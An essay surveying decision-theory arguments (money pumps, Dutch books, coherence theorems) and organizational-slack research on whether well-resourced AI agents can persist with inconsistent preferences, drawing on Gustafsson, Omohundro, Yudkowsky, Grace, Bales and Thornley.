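# Whether abundant resources let AI agents persist with incoherent preferences

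## Inconsistent preferences, sure losses and spare resources

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, under uncertainty. One of its standard arguments is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can accept a series of trades, each of which looks to it like an improvement, and end up with less than it started with. Several writers on artificial intelligence predict that capable AI agents will therefore come to have consistent preferences, because developers and markets will push agents to be competent and these sure losses interfere with competence.

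The prediction depends on the losses mattering. If an agent has a million dollars and loses ten a year through inconsistent preferences, and the parties it deals with have not noticed or do not care, the inconsistency does it little harm, and it is not obvious what would correct it. How far the prediction holds in such a case is a question for economists and organizational researchers as much as for philosophers.

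### The axioms and what they buy

Coherent preferences, in the sense that matters here, are preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The theory deals in prospects, and a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the example of leaving an umbrella at home, which might be the prospect of staying dry with probability 0.2 and getting wet with probability 0.8. Write A ≻ B when the agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ≽ B when it either prefers A or is indifferent. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, with p strictly between 0 and 1. The axioms are then:

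- Completeness: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). The agent can compare any two prospects, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preference behaves like "at least as tall as".
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then for some p and q, pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. The agent will give up a middling prospect for a good enough chance of the best one, and will hold on to it if the risk of the worst is high enough.
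- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange also prefers a coin-flip between apple and pear to a coin-flip between orange and pear.

A representation theorem connects the axioms to a formula. It proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four (for prospects with finitely many outcomes), then there is a function u, which gives each outcome o a number, such that X ≽ Y exactly when

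Σ u(o) p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) p_Y(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of o under prospect X. Each sum is a prospect's expected utility, so the agent chooses as if it worked out the expected utility of every option and took the largest.

The theorem shows only that an agent satisfying the axioms acts as if it had a utility function. It does not show that the agent stores such a function or does any arithmetic. It also puts no limit on what the agent values, so a miser and a philanthropist can both satisfy the axioms. The theorem gives no reason to satisfy them, and philosophers use money-pump arguments to supply one.

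### Three cents a cycle

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) works through these arguments axiom by axiom, and one of its examples shows how easily a sensible person can have cyclic preferences. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers the sweeter cup. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which violates transitivity.

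Suppose each of those preferences is worth at least one cent to her, and she starts with A. She pays a cent to trade A for C, another to trade C for B, and a third to trade B for A. She now holds the cup she began with and is three cents poorer. Her preferences have not changed, so she will repeat the trades, and a hundred cycles will cost her three dollars. A series of trades like this is called a money pump. Each trade is acceptable to the agent, but together they leave it with less of something it values and no gain. The price depends on what the agent would pay. In the story that opens Gustafsson's book, a dean sells a job candidate three contracts in a circle, charging $20 each time.

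The drinker can avoid a sure loss if she knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last. She would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave her with A and three cents poorer. She likes that less than having C and being one cent poorer, so she takes the first swap, refuses the second and stops. She has paid a cent for a cup she prefers to the one she had.

Gustafsson grants this and, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. In his Upfront Money Pump, the drinker again holds A. She is first offered the chance to pay a cent and keep A for good. If she refuses, she can have B for good. If she refuses that too, she chooses between C and A. At the last step she would take C, so at the middle step she is really choosing between B and C, and she would take B. Her opening choice is therefore between A less a cent and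 B, and she pays the cent. She does so even though she knew every offer beforehand and could have kept A for free by refusing all three. A longer version makes her pay over $1,000,000 for A, provided that her preferences stay the same when a small sum is added to the options. Cyclic preferences put no limit on her losses, so whether the total is small depends on which offers she happens to get.

Another reply is that the drinker's preferences don't form a cycle, because "A when I could have had it free" is a different outcome from plain A. Gustafsson answers that if agents may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, no sequence of choices could show that anyone is irrational. He would treat two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. That rule resolves the dispute only for people who already agree about what it is reasonable to care about. An observer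 of an unfamiliar agent may not know whether an apparent cycle is an inconsistency or reflects something the agent cares about that the observer hasn't noticed.

Gustafsson finds money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, though it is disputed whether the one for completeness applies to AI agents. Continuity is the exception. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to escape a 10% chance of some dreaded outcome, and the same to escape a 1% chance, a 0.01% chance or any smaller chance. That is odd, but each payment lowers the chance of the outcome, so the agent does not face a certain loss. Bales thinks this is enough to refute the claim that violating any one of the four axioms leads to a sure loss.

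A Dutch book is the equivalent of a money pump for beliefs. It is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and collects only $1, because exactly one ticket will pay out.

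Both cases are dominated strategies, meaning that each is worse than another available course of action in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Going round the coffee cycle is worse than refusing every swap, and buying both tickets is worse than buying neither. An agent can follow a dominated strategy without being exploited. For example, a company whose managers have circular preferences over three depots may waste fuel moving its stock from A to C, from C to B and back to A. An exploiter finds the inconsistency and deliberately profits from it. Bales thinks the difference matters for how much coherence to expect, because chance events would cause losses only through the inconsistencies they happen to trigger, whereas an adversary can target any of them.

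### Slack

Richard Cyert and James March wrote about spare resources in firms as "organizational slack" in 1956, and gave the usual definition in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They saw a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom needs some payment to stay in. Slack consists of payments to members "in excess of what is required to maintain the organization" (quoted in Sigerstad, 2004, *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?*). For example, a firm can pay higher dividends than shareholders would insist on, charge less than customers would be willing to pay, and give workers and executives more generous wages and perks than they need to stay. Cyert and March thought that nearly every participant gets some slack from time to time.

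Cyert and March expected the excess payments to coalition members to work as a reserve. When conditions worsen, the members bargain again and accept less, and the firm survives on the savings. Later writers also count unclaimed resources as slack. Suzuki (2013), in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*, separates unabsorbed slack, such as cash and marketable securities, from absorbed slack, such as surplus inventory and idle machines. A single AI agent has no coalition to overpay, so its slack has to be defined more broadly as resources beyond what it needs to keep operating.

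Having slack is different from being in a rich environment. Sigerstad compared car manufacturers with their suppliers and found that a firm's past pattern of slack predicted its present pattern much better than the abundance of its environment did. Slack lets an inconsistent agent cover a loss that has already happened, while a rich environment makes it easy to replace what was lost.

Cyert and March also held that success tends to create slack and that slack eases problems of scarcity, in passages quoted by Pitelis (2007) in *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*. If something similar holds for AI agents, the most successful ones may be the least affected by small losses from inconsistent preferences.

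### Four ways to end the year poorer

Suppose a haulage company finishes the year $1,000 worse off than it could have been. The managers may have moved stock around the three depots, as described above, because they have circular preferences. Or they may have consistent preferences but inconsistent beliefs. One office may have given a rise in diesel prices a probability of 0.6 while another gave no rise a probability of 0.6, and the company bought contracts on both sides.

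The company may instead be inefficient. Its preferences are consistent and its probabilities add up, but its drivers take long routes because no one has planned better ones. Economists use the term X-inefficiency for the gap between what a firm produces from its inputs and what it could produce from them. Harvey Leibenstein, who introduced the idea, attributed the gap mainly to poor motivation and missing knowledge. Or the company may be in a weak bargaining position, because only one fuel supplier is within reach and that supplier knows it can charge more.

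Coherent preferences would prevent the circular shuttling, and consistent probabilities would prevent the double bet, but neither would protect against the fuel supplier. Bales emphasizes this point. Employers use economic power, fraudsters use false information, skilled investors use a better understanding of the market, and states use armies, and none of these methods requires the victim to have cyclic preferences. So an agent that satisfied every axiom would still be open to most of the ways people actually take advantage of one another, and doing badly in a negotiation does not show that an agent is incoherent.

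Inefficiency is harder to distinguish from inconsistency, because an outsider sees only the spending. *Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* offers a way to tell them apart. Its model allows a firm to value slack as well as profit, and counts as waste only the costs the firm could have saved while keeping the same output and the same amount of every kind of slack. This is close to a test for dominated strategies. A firm with plush offices and too many staff can pass if it wants those things and pays no more for them than it must, while a lean firm can fail if it could have had the same output and slack for less.

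The same paper concedes that measured waste may reflect outputs the analyst left out. George Stigler similarly complained that Leibenstein never tried to understand where the "inefficient" resources went. Some measured inefficiency will therefore turn out to reflect a preference that no one had counted. The rest may come from ignorance or poor incentives as easily as from cyclic preferences.

Most of the evidence on firms measures their productivity and survival, and neither shows whether a firm's preferences satisfy the axioms, since a coherent firm can fail because demand collapses and an incoherent one can do well because it holds a patent. Such evidence bears on incoherence only by analogy. If competition leaves large and visible waste in place for decades, it would be surprising if it reliably eliminated circular trading that loses a few cents.

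Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three options Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, even though each director's preferences are consistent. Boards keep voting this way in a ruthless commercial environment, so Bales infers that the cycles do little harm or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. He rightly treats this as only suggestive, because it relies on the fact that the practice survives, not on data about how often boards cycle or what they lose when they do.

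### What the dispute turns on

An agent's loss rate is the share of its resources that it loses to its own inconsistency in a given period. This rate depends on how often the agent repeats the losing trades as well as on how much it has. An agent that went round the coffee cycle once a day would lose $10.95 a year, which is about a thousandth of one percent of a million dollars but more than a tenth of $100. If the agent with a million dollars went round once a second, it would lose about $946,000 in a year.

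Bales argues that an agent gains nothing from being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation. A real exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to profit from them and have the right goods to trade, and these conditions may rarely all hold.

An agent that bears its own losses has a reason to look for them, but it may have none if an owner, a customer or a government covers them. Even an agent that bears its losses in full is not always replaced because of them. A company can waste money for years and keep its market, or lose that market to a rival with slightly better margins. A developer can withdraw a model that makes circular trades, or keep it in service because it does everything else well.

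## The view that losses push capable agents towards coherence

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Steve Omohundro (2007) made an early case that AI systems will become coherent without anyone forcing them to. He argued that a system that can improve itself will look for the places where it loses resources and repair them, and will end up maximizing expected utility. In his view, it hardly matters whether engineers start with neural networks, theorem-provers or evolutionary algorithms.

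### A system that repairs itself

John von Neumann, Leonard Savage and other founders of expected utility theory started from axioms and asked readers to agree that a rational agent obeys them. Omohundro thought this a weak basis for predicting machines, since a system that evolved in a complicated way might not obey any particular list of axioms. He therefore asked what an agent loses by breaking them. He uses the word "vulnerability" for anything that uses up an agent's space, time, matter or usable energy with no benefit from the agent's own perspective. One example is a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Even with no one trading with him, the driver will keep going in circles, wasting time and fuel.

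Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, that self-improvement can address weaknesses that evolution and economic competition miss. Evolution corrects only for situations that arise. He gives the example of a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. Similarly, economic competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. A system that inspects its own structure can look for all its weaknesses, including ones that have never harmed it. On this account, an agent will become coherent even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

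Having plenty of resources does not remove an agent's motive to avoid losses, since it may still have a use for the surplus. Omohundro (2013) observes in *Rational agents have universal drives* that more resources usually allow better outcomes. If a charity that spends all it can on $5 mosquito nets wastes $10 a year, it buys two fewer nets each year, whether it has $1,000 or $1 million.

Omohundro adds that a system has an incentive to eliminate its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", a qualification that matters for rich agents. He expects an agent to divide its resources among its parts so that a little more given to any of them would bring the same benefit. For example, he thinks it would keep a full record of meeting a tiger, but compress or forget experiences that are less likely to help it. By the same reasoning, it should leave an inconsistency alone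 if finding and fixing it would take more resources than it saves.

Repairing an incoherent preference benefits a system for as long as it runs, which favours fixing even those that cause small losses. But Omohundro warns that a system may subtly change its goals while modifying itself, and then behave badly by its present standards for the rest of its existence. Suppose an agent with a million dollars loses $10 a year. At 5% interest, stopping the loss forever is worth $200. If the repair has one chance in a thousand of leading the agent to misspend the whole million, its expected cost is $1,000, so the agent does better to accept the yearly loss.

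### Waste without an adversary

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, borrows the driving example and puts the traveller in a taxi. He uses it to answer a natural doubt about money pumps. If an agent pays a penny to go in a circle, somebody else now has the penny, so why is that bad? He replies that the penny can stand for time. The hours the passenger spends riding between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley are lost to everyone, and she could have used them to get something else she wanted.

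Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator called Robert suggests that the losses can be large. Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he spends 1% of his budget to save one life when the same money could have saved thirty. Yudkowsky argues that if no single price per life is consistent with Robert's choices, he could save more people by spending the same money differently (ignoring options that cost more than he has left). Nobody profits from the inconsistency, and a bigger budget would just give Robert more money to misallocate.

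An agent that wants several things can waste them in the same way. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she likes apples, this is worse than making no trades, no matter how much she values oranges.

Yudkowsky does not predict perfect coherence, because it usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to look coherent to humans, who won't be able to spot the mistakes it can't avoid. This prediction is weaker than Omohundro's and is compatible with an agent losing ten dollars out of a million, since an observer might never notice. He also describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. Thornley (2023), in *There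 are no coherence theorems*, denies that the theorems people cite establish the link between incoherence and dominated strategies. Bales, who traces the argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky, also disputes it.

### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour fits some utility function. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) restates his objection using a creature that lies on the ground twitching. The creature maximizes utility perfectly if whatever it does in each situation has a utility of 1 and anything else has a utility of 0. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home may just have wanted a few days in Paris. If every behaviour is compatible with coherence, we cannot infer from an AI's coherence what it will do, or in particular that it will pursue goals in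 a way that endangers people.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, replies that Shah's point concerns what is logically possible, and that coherence can make some behaviours more likely than others without ruling any out. She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs that actually produce its behaviour, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it.

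In one of Grace's examples, an assistant bot agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 plan with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the classes. If the bot really wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, but weighs the two differently in each comparison, then it is giving away money for nothing and has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it enjoys agreeing to things.

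This reply requires preferences that are distinct from behaviour, and Grace admits it is not obvious what those are. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both couples are behaving the same way, but the second couple's conflict is real and will probably change what happens later. For an AI system, someone would have to find a comparable conflict in the mechanism that produces its choices. Grace thinks coherence arguments do not obviously apply to a system that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways.

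Where they do apply, she expects reform to leave an agent much as it was, but less wasteful. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting an elaborate sequence of trades that would justify everything it did before.

### A theorem without trades

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) answer the objection differently in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by fixing in advance what the agent can care about. In their model, the world's state at each time t and the agent's action fully determine the next state. The agent cares only about the state at the final time T. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state at every time. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies are not optimal for any values the agent might place on the final states, unless it values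 them all equally, which is the trivial case.

Write V(S, t) for the best final value that the agent can still reach from state S at time t. The agent can calculate it by working backwards from the end:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), taken over every state S′ that it can reach from S in one move.

An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest V. Suppose the agent can reach both A and B from each of two earlier states, P and Q, and goes to A from P and to B from Q. If the policy is optimal, the choice at P implies that V(A, t) ≥ V(B, t), and the choice at Q implies that V(B, t) ≥ V(A, t), so the two values are equal.

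The policy leads from A to some final state X and from B to some final state Y. Since an optimal policy gets the best result still available, X is worth V(A, t) and Y is worth V(B, t), so X and Y are equally good. If another inconsistent pair of choices links Y to a final state Z in the same way, then X, Y and Z are all equally good. If such pairs link all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that does not care which one it reaches.

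For example, a taxi passenger can travel between any two of three cities, Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose, in one move, but her policy is always to stay where she is. Staying in a city implies that it is at least as good as the other two, so her policy implies that all three are equally good. If she does have a favourite, the policy will leave her somewhere worse unless she starts there. She can lose out this way without meeting an exploiter or trading with anyone.

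The theorem depends on the agent valuing only the final state. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if the agent could also value what happens along the way, any policy would be optimal for some set of values, because one could assign value to each step the policy takes. They conclude that coherence has substantial implications mainly for agents that pursue distant outcomes.

Under that assumption, some waste also does no harm. Suppose the passenger wants to end in Berkeley, each ride takes an hour, and she has ten hours. She can ride in circles for nine of them, choosing inconsistently throughout, and still take the last taxi to Berkeley. Until the end, V is the same in all three cities, so her policy is optimal. An agent with a modest target and time to spare can therefore make many inconsistent choices without loss. Such choices leave an agent worse off only if it cares about what they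 use up. If it wants to finish with as much money as possible, for example, every wasted fare is a loss.

Wentworth and Lorell say that the theorem extends to policies that fall short of the optimum by at most ε. An inconsistent choice between A and B then implies only that V(A, t) and V(B, t) differ by at most ε. This is their reply to the objection that real agents are never fully optimal. The same bound limits how inconsistent a rich agent can be. If the agent does not mind losing $10 on a choice, it can keep choosing inconsistently between outcomes whose values to it differ by up to $10, but not between outcomes whose values differ by $1,000.

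*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* calls its theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty, and the proof fails if the agent cannot observe the whole state. The theorem also needs different routes to lead to the same final state. In the discussion, one reader noted that if only one route leads to each final state, every route is the best way to reach its final state, and one of the authors agreed. Another reader imagined someone who picks Prize Room A when she comes in by the front door and Prize Room B when she comes in by the side door. Her choices conflict only if Room A is the same outcome whichever door she used.

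Another objection was that the theorem assumes the agent assigns values to outcomes, whereas coherence theorems usually try to derive those values from the agent's preferences. The author replied that he starts from the idea of optimizing something far away and asks what a system that does this must look like. The theorem therefore gives a condition for pursuing a distant outcome as well as possible, and an agent that fails to meet it can carry on as before.

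### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace describes a pressure towards coherence, an incentive that may or may not be strong enough to change such an agent. The agent might reform its own preferences, its designers might build in more coherence, or coherent agents might have an advantage in competition. She does not know how strong the pressure is, but she notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. But she allows that reform may be much easier for a machine, and that seeming inconsistent may have benefited humans, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal.

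AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the main author, gives four conditions that must roughly hold before an agent makes itself more coherent:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to give the problem priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is in a position to change its own preferences.

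Slack weakens the condition about priority more than the others. An agent with a million dollars probably has better things to fix than a $10 leak. If it spends $50,000 a year on supplies, a 1% discount would save it fifty times as much. But an agent that always has a use for more money may still fix the leak eventually.

Abundant resources can make incoherent preferences either easier or harder to detect. Each preference may look sensible until the agent checks it against the others, and an agent with preferences over 1,000 options has 499,500 pairs to compare. A rich agent can pay for that computation, but a poor one is more likely to notice that something is wrong, because a missing $10 is easier to spot in an account of $100 than in one of $1 million. Omohundro's self-inspecting system would find the loss even in a large account, but an agent that investigates only when its accounts look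 odd probably would not.

Slack doesn't change an agent's motivation to make its preferences coherent. AI Impacts mentions that an agent might notice it is losing money and conclude that this is good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges it liked. It could conclude this however much money it had. Wealth also doesn't usually determine whether an agent can change its own preferences. A language model with no access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can't edit them unless it can buy that access.

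A developer or another outside party with power over an agent may correct its incoherent preferences, most obviously by training it further. The agent's own spare resources then matter much less. If a million copies of a model each lose $10 a year and the developer bears the cost, the developer loses $10 million a year and might prevent the whole loss with one fix.

AI Impacts is less sure that developers would aim for coherence, because a developer wants the agent's preferences to match its own. Grace gives the example of an agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays, which is coherent. If its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better, and the owner has a reason to change the agent. By the same logic, a developer that has inconsistent preferences, or that does not bear the losses, may have no reason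 to make the agent more coherent.

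## The view that agents with enough to spare can stay inconsistent

An agent may also do well without resolving its inconsistencies. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Richard Cyert and James March argued that ordinary firms carry on even though their people want incompatible things and no contract settles the conflict for good. Philosophers writing about AI have since questioned, on other grounds, whether a capable agent needs consistent preferences.

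### A quarrel that nobody has to settle

Cyert and March called the way firms handle conflicting goals the "quasi-resolution of conflict". The firm treats each goal as a separate constraint, a level to reach, instead of weighing goals against each other. Each department works on its own problem and pursues its own goal, which Cyert and March called local rationality. When two goals collide, the firm attends to them in turn. In Cyert and March's example, which Jonaityte and Warglien repeat in *Attention and Organizations*, a firm under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy customers can deal with one demand first and the other later. Jonaityte and Warglien add that when attention to goals is limited, a shift in attention changes the order of preferences. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, lists slack as one of the things that let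 firms function while such conflicts continue.

For example, a bicycle wholesaler might have $700,000 to divide between cash and bicycles that cost it $400 each. The sales manager wants a full warehouse so that shops never have to wait, and insists on at least 1,000 bicycles. The finance manager wants an empty warehouse because stock ties up money, and insists on at least $200,000 in the bank. Meeting both minimums takes $600,000, so the company can do it with $100,000 left over, without anyone having to say how much cash a bicycle in the warehouse is worth.

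Now suppose the company loses $200,000. It can keep 1,000 bicycles but only $100,000 in the bank, or $200,000 in the bank but only 750 bicycles. The managers must decide whether the last 250 bicycles matter more than $100,000 in cash, a question they could ignore while they had money to spare.

Slack can also let a company make decisions that contradict each other. The richer company described earlier has 1,000 bicycles and $300,000 in the bank. In March a shop complains about a delay, and the sales manager spends $100,000 on 250 more bicycles. In June nobody is complaining, the finance manager notices the bank balance, and the company sells the 250 bicycles to a discounter for $380 each. It again has 1,000 bicycles, but only $295,000. If the extra stock brought in no extra sales, the company has followed a dominated strategy and lost $5,000. It met both minimums throughout, and a decent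 year's profit will cover the loss. If the company had started with only $600,000, the March order would have broken the finance manager's minimum, and the two managers would have had to argue before spending anything.

Some evidence suggests that trouble makes firms rank their goals. *Content and process* describes a study by Gaba and Greve of how airlines change their fleets. Replacing aircraft models with poor safety records is expensive, so safety and profit conflict, at least in the short run. The airlines nevertheless responded more strongly to safety problems when their profits were low. Gaba and Greve argue that falling short on both goals makes managers fear for the company's survival, so they prioritize the goal they think survival depends on. *Content and process* also covers a study by Rowley and colleagues, in which firms with both poor profits and a poor outside rating for governance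 were the least likely to adopt the practices that the rating rewards, presumably because they put profit first. Neither study tests whether a firm's preferences satisfy the axioms, and managers may drop a ranking adopted in an emergency once it is over.

But slack may not last. Pitelis contrasts Cyert and March with the economist Edith Penrose, who thought managers look for profitable uses for spare resources because the firm has already paid for them. An ambitious manager might soon put the wholesaler's spare $100,000 into a line of scooters, and sales and finance would start arguing again. Pitelis expects firms to use slack to ease internal conflict when their members are at odds and competition is weak, and to use it for innovation when members work well together and competition is intense.

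A single AI agent has no departments, but it could have several aims without any rule for trading one off against another, and act on whichever one its latest instructions bring up.

### What an advanced AI would gain from immunity

Bales does not start from organizations, but he also doubts that success requires full consistency. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do creative, scientific, economic, political and military work at roughly a human level. He divides the case for expecting such systems to maximize expected utility into three premises:

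- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it will accept some series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: artificial general intelligence will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that these systems act as if they maximize expected utility helps us predict what they will do.

Bales rejects all three premises. The first two imply that the systems will satisfy the axioms, and the representation theorem shows that any system that does so can be modelled as maximizing expected utility. The third is needed because a model that predicts nothing would be of little use.

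The claim that incoherent agents are exploitable fails because of continuity, the one axiom for which nobody has found a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Let A⁻ be A minus a penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. Then it also prefers A⁻ to all of those gambles, so it will pay a penny to remove even a one-in-a-billion chance of C. This is not a money pump, because the agent gets rid of a risk in exchange for the penny.

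Bales adds that an AI might violate continuity because of what its designers wanted. If it treats suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer, it may treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler might then promise it infinite value for £100. But Bales doubts that the swindler would get the money, because the agent would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether £100 could do more toward the same end elsewhere.

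His case against Avoidance does not depend on continuity. He accepts that human effort, selection among systems and the use of AI to improve AI will make systems more competent and therefore probably less exploitable, but he doubts that they will become immune. Immunity also has drawbacks, and it is of little use if nobody is in a position to exploit the agent, or if anyone who wants to can use force, fraud or better information instead.

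Making an AI's preferences satisfy the axioms takes effort that developers could instead spend teaching it about financial markets, which would protect it from investors who understand them better. Consistency also requires computation. An agent that describes the world by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states to consider, and the number doubles with each further fact. It can use a cruder description, which misses some of the world's detail, or an approximate method, which falls short of full consistency.

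Repairing inconsistent preferences has another drawback when an AI is designing its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it must remove at least one of these. If the successor prefers A to C, it will give up resources to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C to A, so it sees the successor as giving up resources for something worse. This is a difficulty for Omohundro's prediction that a self-improving system will repair its inconsistencies, because the system has to judge each repair by its current preferences.

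Bales also mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions and have preferences about them, so more of its preferences can conflict. He rightly doesn't treat this as decisive, since people also face more complicated choices than animals do. He doesn't put numbers on the costs and benefits, so his conclusion that the costs of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits is a judgement. It is compatible with a weaker prediction he finds reasonable, that advanced AI will move closer to consistency, especially in situations it meets often and where exploitation is a serious risk.

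Bales objects to Informativeness with much the same point as Shah, that any behaviour fits some utility function. He proposes limiting the utility functions we may attribute to an AI, perhaps to fairly simple ones, which requires already knowing something about the AI. The argument from slack needs the same limit, because if we can explain every circular trade as a taste for circular trades, a rich agent that makes them isn't inconsistent.

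### Refusing to go back

Thornley goes further than Bales and argues that an agent can violate an axiom without ever being open to a sure loss. *There are no coherence theorems* reviews the theorems that writers on AI usually cite. Representation theorems connect axioms to a formula and don't involve losses. Dutch book results constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does link expected utility to avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they rest on assumptions about how agents choose, and Gustafsson assumes completeness in all his arguments for the other three axioms.

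An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It may be indifferent, as between two pots of $10, in which case adding a dollar to either pot makes it prefer that pot. Or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. For example, an agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Such an agent violates completeness, even though it still has to do something when faced with the two options.

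A gap in an agent's preferences seems to make a money pump possible. Suppose the agent can take an egg and a dollar, or go on to a second choice between an album and the egg alone. It has no preference between the album and either version of the egg, so it might go on and then pick the egg alone, ending up with a dollar less than it could have had.

Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After passing up the egg with the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and takes the album. It has lost nothing by its own standards, because it does not prefer the egg and the dollar to the album.

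The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if the agent knows what choices are coming, reasons backwards from the last one, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it turns down X and then has to choose between B and C. The rule could make it act against a preference only if it prefers X to B and B to C, because the rule would then forbid B and leave it with C. But by transitivity, it would also prefer X to C. Since both options are worse than X, an agent that saw this coming would have taken X.

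In another version of Gustafsson's money pump, the agent's preferences compel it to take a loss. This version relies on the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on the choices still ahead. Thornley replies that we can use this principle to predict how AI agents will behave only if they actually follow it. An agent that can protect itself by considering its past choices has good reason to do so.

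### Replies to Thornley

Several commenters objected to the essay's title, since the theorems exist and obviously have something to do with coherence. Thornley replied that he was denying only that theorems show every agent that fails to maximize expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Other objections concern the rule itself.

An agent that follows the rule may come to look as if its preferences were complete. Once it has chosen the album over the egg plus a dollar, it will always choose the album over the egg alone. One commenter argued that after enough choices like this, an observer would see complete preferences, whatever was going on inside the agent. Thornley agreed that a wide enough variety of past choices would have this effect, but thought it might take a very long time or never happen. A single choice has little effect, since the agent may still have no preference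 between the album and the egg plus two dollars. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves.

Another commenter pointed out that the rule takes up memory, which the agent might put to better use. So violating completeness uses up a little memory, which an agent with plenty of resources can spare more easily than one with few.

Chance causes a different problem for the rule. Suppose an agent chooses a lottery ticket over $50 because the ticket is worth more on average, but the ticket pays only $10. Someone then offers the agent $49 for its $10. The rule would forbid the swap, because $49 is less than the $50 the agent turned down. Refusing would be absurd, so Thornley limited the rule to cases in which the agent has learned nothing new about the outcomes since its earlier choice.

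The rule also works less well when the agent doesn't know what offers are coming. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It chooses C over A, then pays a cent to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It ends up with A, but two cents poorer than if it had chosen A at the start, as it would have done had it foreseen the offers. Without foresight, it can avoid the loss by following the rule, but then it has to refuse B, which it prefers to C. In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley said he had become less convinced that advanced AI would know its trades in advance, and that there might therefore be reason to expect it to have transitive preferences. This concession is substantial because agents that deal with strangers rarely know the next offer. He also noted that complete preferences don't protect against bad surprises. An agent with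 complete preferences can still pass up $10 because it wrongly expects $11, and then find only $9 on offer.

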